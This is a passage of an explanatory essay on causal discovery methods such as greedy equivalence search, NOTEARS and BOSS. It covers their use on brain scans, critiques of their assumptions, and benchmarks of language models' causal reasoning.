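No program could score every graph, so Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the edge that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it removes edges in the same way. It needs the second phase because an edge added early can become redundant. For example, if the program had joined rain directly to slipperiness, it could delete that edge once the edges through wetness explained the correlation. Meek proposed the basic idea in 1995, and in 2002 David Chickering proved that GES finds the right equivalence class if the sample is large enough and the assumptions hold. Like PC, it cannot choose a graph within the class.

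With a million variables, the first step alone must consider about 500 billion pairs. Ramsey (2015) recalls in *Scaling up Greedy Causal Search for Continuous Variables* that the group had previously managed only 5,000 variables, which took days of computation. His faster version keeps a sorted list of possible gains, and after adding an edge, it rescores only the candidates that touch it. It also divides the scoring among many processors. It never joins two uncorrelated variables, a shortcut that made it about five times faster on a laptop.

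In *A million variables and more* (2016), Ramsey, Madelyn Glymour, Clark Glymour and a colleague tested this program, Fast Greedy Equivalence Search (fGES), on simulated data with 1,000 samples. In the table, precision is the share of the program's edges or arrowheads that were correct, and recall is the share of the true ones that it found.

| Simulated data | Edge precision | Edge recall | Arrowhead precision | Arrowhead recall |
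|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 continuous variables, 30,000 edges | 99.8% | 94.6% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,000,000 continuous variables, 1,000,000 edges | 93.9% | 94.8% | 83.1% | 90.6% |
| 30,000 three-valued variables, 60,000 edges | 99.97% | 45.9% | 86.4% | 23.9% |

In a single run, the million-variable search took 11 hours on 120 processors, found about 948,000 of the million true edges and added about 62,000 false ones. *Fast, Accurate Causal Search Algorithms from the Center for Causal Discovery (CCD)* (Danks, Ramsey and colleagues, 2016), a conference abstract from the same year, gave a precision of better than 98 percent for a million variables, which is higher than the published figure.

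Recovering most of a graph from data with a thousand times more variables than samples is remarkable, but the simulation favored the method in several ways. The data came from a graph with no loops and no hidden common causes, as GES requires. The graph was also sparse, with an average of two neighbors per variable, and every direct effect was between 0.5 and 1.5 in size.

The size of the effects matters because the score penalizes each added edge. Adding a first cause to a variable changes the score by −n ln(1 − r²) − c ln n, where n is the number of samples and r is the correlation between the two variables. Ramsey and colleagues set c to 4. With 1,000 samples, the penalty, c ln n, is 27.6, and an edge improves the score only if the correlation is above about 0.17. If the cause and the noise each have a variance of 1 and nothing else affects the outcome, an effect of 0.5 produces a correlation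 of 0.45, far above the threshold. In a data set full of weak effects, a program with the same settings would miss many edges.

The simulation shows that the search works when its assumptions are true, and how often sampling error still leads to mistakes. It doesn't test whether genes or brain regions meet those assumptions. If they have unmeasured common causes, GES will systematically add false edges.

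### Finding the arrows in a brain

Ramsey and colleagues also ran fGES on a real functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan of one person at rest. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as a sign of activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels. They used about 51,000 voxels, covering the whole cortex. At the lowest penalty that was practical to run, the search took 14 hours and returned 127,533 edges, all but 252 of them with a direction.

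Raising the penalty tenfold left 6,013 edges, and 93 percent of those had also appeared at the lowest penalty. The output was therefore fairly stable across settings, but a wrong edge could appear at both. The paper states that the application "only illustrates possibilities". Even in one person, voxels can shift by millimeters between scans, so different scans would produce quite different graphs.

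The arrows are especially doubtful. Brain regions influence each other in both directions, but fGES assumes there are no loops. Timing is little help, because a scanner records each voxel about every two seconds and signals cross the brain much faster. Sanchez-Romero, Glymour and colleagues (2016) were more cautious in *Towards a Causome of the Brain*, which used 60 resting scans of one person. They reported only undirected connections and said they were still working on direction and feedback.

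Even an undirected causal graph improves on the usual maps of brain activity. If region A drives B and B drives C, a map of correlations will also join A to C. Holding all other regions fixed removes that false edge but can create another between two regions that both drive a third. Searches such as PC and GES can avoid both mistakes.

The group's Fast Adjacency Skewness algorithm (FASK) first finds the edges, then orients them using the lopsidedness of the signals' distributions, a clue like the one LiNGAM uses. *Whole-brain causal discovery using fMRI*, a 2025 comparison, tested FASK because it can handle feedback loops and effects that occur between one scan and the next. FASK still requires data from all the relevant regions.

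Researchers can also settle direction by intervening. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, a 2019 review, describes how Dubois and colleagues ran fGES on a large collection of resting scans to get a set of equivalent graphs. They then electrically stimulated one patient's brain to determine which of those graphs applied to that patient.

According to *Causal Discovery for fMRI data*, a 2023 paper, fGES also becomes slower and less accurate when each variable has many neighbors, as brain regions do. In the same year, Ramsey and others introduced the Best Order Score Search, or BOSS, in *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs*. BOSS searches for an order in which causes come before their effects. Given a candidate order, such as rain, sprinkler, wetness, slipperiness, it chooses each variable's direct causes only from the variables that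 come earlier, so no loop can arise. It then moves variables to other positions whenever that raises the score, and stores earlier calculations to avoid repeating them. BOSS can handle hundreds of highly connected variables, but it still can't represent causes that form a loop.

### "No real success stories"

The statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys denied that the programs discover causes at all. They reviewed *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in 1996, and a collection of Freedman's papers reprinted the review as *The Grand Leap* (2009). They granted that the algorithms were "computationally impressive", but objected that the book claimed to turn association into causation without requiring knowledge of the subject, and had "no real success stories to report". In their view, the book solved a mathematical problem far removed from drawing causal conclusions from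 imperfect data.

The group answered in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search* (1997). According to PhilArchive's summary, the group replied that the algorithms accept background knowledge as an optional input and that the book proved them correct under clearly stated assumptions. The first point meets the charge that the programs exclude expert knowledge. A user can tell Tetrad, for instance, that a person's exam results cannot affect their year of birth. But a proof that assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes gives no reason to believe that a particular survey satisfies either assumption.

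Freedman and Humphreys remained unconvinced in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* (1999). They called the claims "premature at best", said that the theorems had no implications for samples of any realistic size, and considered the book's own examples signs of failure. In the next article in the same volume of the journal *Synthese*, Glymour replied to another critic, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. He named biology, economics, educational research, geology and space physics as fields in which people had applied the techniques successfully.

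An application might be called successful, however, because experts found the program's graph plausible or because the program predicted the result of an experiment that nobody had yet done. Only such a prediction would answer Freedman and Humphreys, and there were few in the 1990s. Their point about sample size also turned out to be largely right, and two members of the Carnegie Mellon group helped to prove it.

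### Effects that nearly cancel

Earlier theorems had established that, for any given faithful graph, the chance of error approaches zero as the sample grows. But a researcher needs a sample size at which the chance of error is small whichever graph is true. In *Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), James Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Larry Wasserman proved that, under the usual assumptions, no such sample size exists if there may be hidden common causes or the time order is unknown. The result applies to every possible method, including Bayesian ones.

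Scheines's tax example shows the difficulty once the effects have sizes. Let the tax rate's direct effect on revenue be 0.3, its effect on the economy −0.6, and the economy's effect on revenue 0.5. All three variables are on a scale with a variance of 1. The correlation between the tax rate and revenue is then

0.3 + (−0.6 × 0.5) = 0.

PC deletes the edge between the tax rate and revenue because the two are independent with nothing held fixed. The economy is still connected to both, so the program labels it a collider and returns tax rate → economy ← revenue, with the second arrow backwards. An official who trusted this graph would correctly expect a tax rise to leave revenue unchanged, but would wrongly conclude that stimulating the economy could not raise revenue. More data would not expose the mistake, because the false graph implies the same independence found in the data.

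Defenders of faithfulness reply, with good reason, that the three effects have zero probability of canceling exactly if their values are drawn from any smooth distribution. Any difference in size between the direct and indirect effects restores the correlation, and a large enough sample will reveal it.

Near-cancellation is harder to dismiss. If the direct effect is 0.35, the correlation is 0.05. Faithfulness now holds, but a standard test at the 5 percent level detects that correlation in only about 35 percent of samples of 1,000. In the other 65 percent, the program is likely to make the same mistake as before. In samples of 10,000, the test almost always detects the correlation. But if the direct effect is 0.31, the correlation is 0.01, and the test detects it in only about 17 percent of samples of that size. For every sample size, some effects are close enough to cancellation to lead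 the program to this mistake, and the researcher does not know the effects in advance.

Such cases are common enough to matter. Exact cancellations occupy no volume in the space of possible effects, but near-cancellations do, and with many variables, effects could nearly cancel along many routes. Some systems are also designed to cancel effects. A thermostat turns up the heating when it is cold outside, so the indoor temperature hardly varies with the weather, even though the weather affects it.

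Jiji Zhang and Spirtes proposed a stronger assumption in 2003, called *strong faithfulness*. It requires every correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to exceed some minimum size, including correlations that remain when other variables are held fixed. If that minimum were 0.1, the assumption would exclude both of the near-cancellations above, and one could calculate a sample size that keeps the chance of error low for linear Gaussian models. But Caroline Uhler and three co-authors showed in 2013 that a large share of the possible effect strengths can violate strong faithfulness, even for graphs of moderate size.

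Another option is to make weaker assumptions. Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes (2006) divided faithfulness into a part about edges and a part about directions, and showed that if the first part holds, a program can check the second. Their conservative version of PC looks at all the sets of neighbors that separate two variables. It orients the arrows only if the variable between the two belongs to all of those sets or to none of them, and otherwise marks the case as ambiguous. This prevents some false arrows but does not help with the tax example, where the program has already deleted a real edge.

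The tax example is especially difficult because its three variables form a triangle, with an edge between every pair. If the indirect route from A to D instead runs through two variables, B and C, and exactly cancels the direct effect, no graph without the edge A–D can reproduce the other independences and dependences. GES can then eventually find the true graph. In 2014, Spirtes and Zhang used this difference to obtain uniform guarantees from an assumption that restricts only triangles. The fast search of 2016 loses this advantage because it does not join uncorrelated variables and so leaves out A–D. Its developers acknowledged that it behaves like PC in this respect.

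Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, by contrast, need no new assumption to defend methods that reverse their conclusions no more often than they must. Their argument gives scientists a good reason to keep using the best available method. It is much less reassuring to a doctor who has to choose a treatment now and cannot tell whether the current causal arrow will later reverse.

### Tests against experiments

The programs come with no guarantee for a given sample, so users can only check the output. Didelez (2025), in *Discussion of Anne's OCIS Talk*, holds that the ultimate test of a causal claim is to carry out the intervention. She also quotes Dominik Janzing, who helped develop some of the methods for nonlinear data, as saying that results are often wrong and "we rarely know whether they are wrong".

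Researchers often have to rely on weaker evidence, such as agreement among separate samples. *Causal discovery replicates symptomatic and functional interrelations of posttraumatic stress* applied a combination of greedy search and FCI to five separate groups of patients, including civilians, veterans and active-duty soldiers. Agreement among the groups makes it less likely that a result was due to chance in one sample, but it does not rule out a bias that affects all five, such as patients describing every symptom as worse when they are in a low mood.

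Genetics allows a stricter test, because laboratories can suppress thousands of genes one at a time and measure the effect on the others. In *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues (2025) tested a range of methods, including PC and GES, on data from experiments on two human cell lines. The data included more than 200,000 measurements of cells in which a gene had been suppressed. If a method drew an arrow from gene A to gene B, they checked whether B's activity changed in cells where A was suppressed. A change confirms that A affects B, though perhaps only through other genes.

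Many of the methods scaled poorly to so many genes, which limited their performance. On these data, methods that used the experiments as well as observations of undisturbed cells did no better than methods that used observations alone. They should have had a large advantage, because interventions reveal causal directions that observations leave undetermined.

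## What has machine learning taken from this work, and does today's AI need it?

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues write in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that machine learning and the study of causal graphs "arose and developed separately". Most machine learning researchers wanted accurate predictions on new data of the same kind as the old, and correlations are enough for that. The two fields now borrow from each other, but only some of what machine learning has borrowed came from Glymour's group.

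### Turning graph search into calculus

The four inventors of the NOTEARS method worked at Carnegie Mellon but outside Glymour's group, whose fast greedy search was the main competing method. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) aimed to find causal graphs the way engineers train neural networks, by adjusting many numbers at once to reduce an error. PC and GES cannot work that way because they add or delete one edge at a time, and an edge is either present or absent.

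NOTEARS replaces the graph with a table of numbers, **W**. Each entry is the strength of one variable's direct effect on another, and zero means no arrow. The program looks for the table that best predicts each variable from its causes, with a penalty that pushes weak effects toward zero. It must also rule out loops, which seems to be a yes-or-no matter. The inventors' main contribution was a smooth formula for it:

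h(**W**) = tr(e^(**W**∘**W**)) − d

Here d is the number of variables and **W**∘**W** is the table with every entry squared. The exponential adds up routes of every length along the arrows, giving longer routes less weight. The trace, tr, keeps only the routes that return to their start. So h is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. If X and Y affect each other with strength 1, h is about 1.09. If both effects are 0.5, h is about 0.06, and if either effect is zero, h is zero. A standard optimizer can therefore shrink a loop gradually until one of its arrows disappears.

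The method takes about 50 lines of Python. In simulations with 10 to 100 variables, it was more accurate than PC and LiNGAM, and it clearly beat the fast greedy search on graphs with many arrows. It had no such advantage on real data, which consisted of 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells. Biologists accept a graph of 20 arrows for these molecules. Each program's output needed 22 corrections, counting every arrow to add, delete or reverse, while an empty graph would have needed 20.

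Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found a likely reason for the difference. Suppose A causes B, B equals A plus noise, and A and the noise each have a variance of 1. B then has a variance of 2. NOTEARS scores a graph by adding up the variance it leaves unexplained. The graph A→B leaves 1 for A and 1 for B, a total of 2. The graph B→A leaves 2 for B and 0.5 for A, a total of 2.5, so the program correctly chooses A→B. Recording A in millimeters instead of centimeters raises its variance to 100. The totals become 101 and 52, and the program reverses the arrow, even though A still causes B.

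In typical simulations, variance builds up from cause to effect, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise. Reisach and colleagues found that on average more than 94 percent of the directed paths in their simulated graphs led from a variable with lower variance to one with higher. In the protein data the figure was 57 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. On the simulated data, a crude program that sorted the variables by variance, then regressed each on the ones before it, matched NOTEARS. When the researchers put all the variables on the same scale, NOTEARS recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

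PC and the fast greedy search should give the same graph whatever the units. The NOTEARS formula for loops is still correct, and researchers can combine it with other scores, but much of the evidence that NOTEARS outperformed the older methods was an artifact of the simulations. Glymour's group has since taken up continuous optimization too. The CMU CLeaR-Aether Group lists a 2024 best paper award for work by its member Ignavier Ng on using it for causal discovery.

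### Finding the variables as well as the arrows

PC starts from a table with a named column for each variable. A camera supplies only pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. Schölkopf and colleagues call the resulting task *causal representation learning*: learning from raw data both the underlying variables and the causal relations among them. They write the raw data as

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

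where S₁ to Sₙ are the causal variables and G is an unknown function that turns them into, say, an image. The program sees only X.

The task is hopeless without further clues, because infinitely many sets of variables fit the same data. A program could describe a cube's position by its height and its distance from the wall, or equally well by the sum and difference of the two. As a clue, Schölkopf and colleagues propose that a change in the world usually alters only a few mechanisms. A finger pushing a cube changes thousands of pixels but only two positions, the finger's and the cube's. A program should therefore prefer variables that describe changes simply.

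Glymour's group had long worked on a restricted version of this problem, using tetrad tests and BuildPureClusters to look for hidden traits behind questionnaire answers, but only in linear models. Kun Zhang is the more direct link, since he worked at Schölkopf's institute before joining Carnegie Mellon.

In 2025 Zijian Li, Zhang and six co-authors published *On the identification of temporal causal representation with instantaneous dependence*, about recovering the hidden variables behind recordings such as video when those variables affect each other both within a frame and from one frame to the next. Under the paper's assumptions, each variable the program recovers corresponds to exactly one true variable, though perhaps on a different scale. The probabilities of the hidden variables must be smooth and never zero, the past must influence the present in sufficiently varied ways, and the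 hidden variables must have few direct connections with each other. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) uses a linear version of this reasoning to look for concepts inside language models, and adds that the causal graph among the concepts is then identifiable too.

Users have to assume that the connections are sparse enough, because nobody can check this before finding the variables. Like the early guarantees for PC, this guarantee doesn't establish how often a program will be right on limited data.

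The study of neural networks has also taken up *causal abstraction*, partly through Frederick Eberhardt, the former Carnegie Mellon student who worked on choosing experiments. Causal abstraction concerns when a coarse causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. The network receives 2, 3 and 4 in one run and 5, 1 and 7 in a second. The researcher copies the activity of the neurons that supposedly hold the first sum from the second run into the first. If the coarse model is right, the output of the first run should change from 9 to 6 + 4 = 10. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published a theory of such summaries in 2019, and in 2020 they and Eberhardt extended it to summaries that are only approximately right. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues,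 cites both papers and proposes causal abstraction as the theoretical foundation for work on the inner mechanisms of AI models.

### Does prediction already teach causes?

Carnegie Mellon's public position is that today's AI lacks causal understanding. Johnson writes in *Peacocks Eating Ice Cream*, an October 2025 university news story about Zhang and Spirtes's research, that AI systems lack people's ability to identify causes in data and instead make "educated guesses" from past patterns. In the title's example, a graduate student suggests that an image generator might struggle to draw a peacock eating ice cream because its training data may never have combined the two. The story reports no test of this. Carnegie Mellon's *Foundations of AI* also calls causal knowledge an "extremely important limitation" of AI.

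A proof by Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they showed that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. For example, an agent might have to guess whether a pavement is slippery, knowing that a hose will wet it with probability q and that otherwise a worker will spread grit, which makes it safe. If a wet pavement is slippery 80 percent of the time, the chance that this one is slippery is 0.8q, and the best guess switches from "safe" to "slippery" when q passes 0.625. An observer who sees the switch at 0.625 can calculate the 80 percent. If the switch came at the same point when someone dried the pavement instead of wetting it, wetness would have no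 effect on slipperiness. With enough such tests, the observer can reconstruct the whole causal graph, including variables that the agent never sees.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must choose well after outside changes to any variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of those changes. It is told what has changed but is not retrained. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment but must not affect it, which excludes most of what a robot does. Like the faithfulness assumption, the theorem sets aside rare cases in which effects are finely tuned. If the agent is only close to optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model and may miss weak arrows.

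None of this shows that any existing AI system is robust enough for the theorem to apply, or that training on prediction would produce one that is. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. For example, a system that learns only to predict measurements from X→Y→Z cannot rule out the equivalent graph X←Y←Z, so by the theorem it must fail after some changes. The theorem therefore gives the Carnegie Mellon group a better argument than the peacock does.

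Language models are in a stronger position than such a system, because their training text describes experiments as well as correlations. There is also evidence that a network can learn more than surface patterns from prediction. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the network's predictions changed to match.

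Later work extends the result to agents whose decisions affect their environment, according to *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026). *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, gives a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. These agents must have learned to predict the effects of their actions, but that is narrower than knowing the full causal graph.

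### Testing language models

A language model can correctly identify which of two things causes the other by recalling it from text, as with smoking and cancer, by inferring it from patterns in data, or by running causal discovery software. A good score on one of these tasks is little evidence of ability at the others.

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed a test, Corr2Cause, whose variables have names like A, B and C so that models can't answer by recalling facts. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal relation. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other, "A directly causes C" is valid, because C must be a collider, meaning a common effect of A and B. If A and B become independent only given C, the same claim is invalid,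 because three different graphs fit.

The test's designers generated every distinct loop-free graph with two to six variables, 6,325 in all, and grouped them into 2,376 equivalence classes. They counted a claim as valid only if it held in every graph of the class. They based the test on this reasoning, which the PC algorithm performs. They scored models with F1, which combines precision and recall, so a model gains nothing by always answering "invalid", even though that answer would be right about 85 percent of the time.

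Researchers tested 17 models in 2023, and none did well. Further training on similar questions raised the best score to 94.7, but it fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims, because the model had learned the phrasing better than the reasoning.

Two later papers gave models the steps of PC to follow. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, turned each step into a separate question and improved the results of five models, even when the variables were renamed or the claims reworded. Their co-author Arthur Gretton had earlier worked with Tillman and Spirtes on kPC. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tried newer models that reason at length before answering, and compared one prompt that outlined the whole algorithm with a series of four prompts.

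| Model and method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 29.1 |
| BART MNLI, the best untrained result of 2023 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt, 2025 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts, 2025 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, one prompt, 2025 | 66.3 |
| o3-mini, four prompts, 2025 | 83.8 |

Even the single prompt of 2025 contained an outline of PC, so the table does not show how much the models themselves had improved. It does show that language models can do at least some of this kind of inference. But a conventional program can answer every question in Corr2Cause correctly, since a program produced the answers. Real data, unlike these questions, also do not come with a list of true independences.

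Current models do very well when they can write code and are given a description of the causes. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models a short story and a table of artificial data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unmeasured property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The models had to estimate effects, choose which variables to hold fixed, or recognize that the data could not answer the question. On the questions with right-or-wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 percent and GPT-5.5 81.0 percent. However, the stories state what causes what, so the test measures what an analyst does after causal discovery. A high score does not show that a model could have found the causal graph from the table.

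### Adults, children and a machine that lights up

A third kind of test, in which the model can run its own experiments, comes from psychological research that Glymour helped to shape. In 2004 Alison Gopnik, Glymour, Danks and three co-authors proposed that children learn about causes by building something like a causal graph and revising it as evidence arrives. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes learning, on this view, as a change of theory rather than a gradual accumulation of associations. Glymour also worked with Gopnik and Laura Schulz on a 2007 study of how preschool children learn from interventions.

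The standard apparatus is the "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. The word "blicket" is invented, so nobody can answer from memory. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) reported that language models struggled to work out the machine's rules, even when given data that children had produced.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, repeated the comparison with newer models in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026). The machine had four objects. Under an "or" rule, any active object turned it on, while under an "and" rule, all the active objects had to be present. The participants chose their own tests, then had to name the active objects and the rule.

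| Participant | Solved, "or" rule | Solved, "and" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The "and" rule is harder because a success with two objects on the machine doesn't show whether both were needed. GPT-5 solved 92 percent of its trials under that rule, and the adults solved 67 percent. Samiei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models lag behind the "top-performing" people. They define that group as the six participants in each condition who got everything right, so no model could have scored higher. Those six did need fewer tests under the "and" rule, averaging 8.5 compared with 10.4 for GPT-5 when it succeeded.

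The comparison is limited because the models' 24 trials repeated six arrangements of the objects four times each, and there were only 32 possible explanations. Still, GPT-5, which is no longer among the strongest models, outperformed the average adult at finding unfamiliar causes by experiment. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI systems cannot identify causes.

The study also supports Glymour's long-standing emphasis on interventions. Under the "and" rule, adults who ran the tests themselves identified the right objects 69 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for those who watched someone else's tests.

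### Should a language model settle the arrows?

When PC leaves an edge without a direction, a researcher can now ask a language model which way it points, and there is a good case for doing so. In the car data, PC's output had fuel economy causing a car's weight, a mistake that is easy to correct with general knowledge. Tetrad has always let human experts supply such knowledge, and language models are trained on more text than any expert has read.

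*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a careful way to use a language model. The program prompts the model for causal arrows, keeps only those on which repeated answers agree, and treats them as assumptions it can drop if they conflict with the independences in the data. To reduce the advantage of recall, the tests use randomly generated graphs instead of famous examples that the model may have memorized.

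*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) rejects even this, arguing that a model's output should never determine, directly or indirectly, whether an arrow exists or which way it points. A model that repeats a published claim adds no new evidence for it. If the literature is wrong, the model will probably be wrong too, and a graph that mixes its answers with the results of statistical tests will look better supported than it is.

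The error rates partly support this objection. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 openly downloadable models about possible arrows in six well-known graphs. The models accepted 36.0 percent of the arrows that reversed the true direction, 40.0 percent of those between variables with only an indirect connection, and 28.2 percent of the other false arrows. Much of the problem is therefore a general tendency to draw too many arrows. These models, and the stronger ones that the test left out, may do better at the easier task of choosing between two directions for an edge that PC has already found.

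Kumar and colleagues recommend using the answers as "soft causal priors", starting assumptions that evidence can outweigh, and checking them against outside evidence. This is sensible for cars or smoking, where the model can draw on decades of experiments, but it helps much less with two genes that nobody has studied together. PC may leave the edge between them undirected, and the model has no earlier findings to draw on, so a biologist would find the direction by suppressing one gene and measuring the other.
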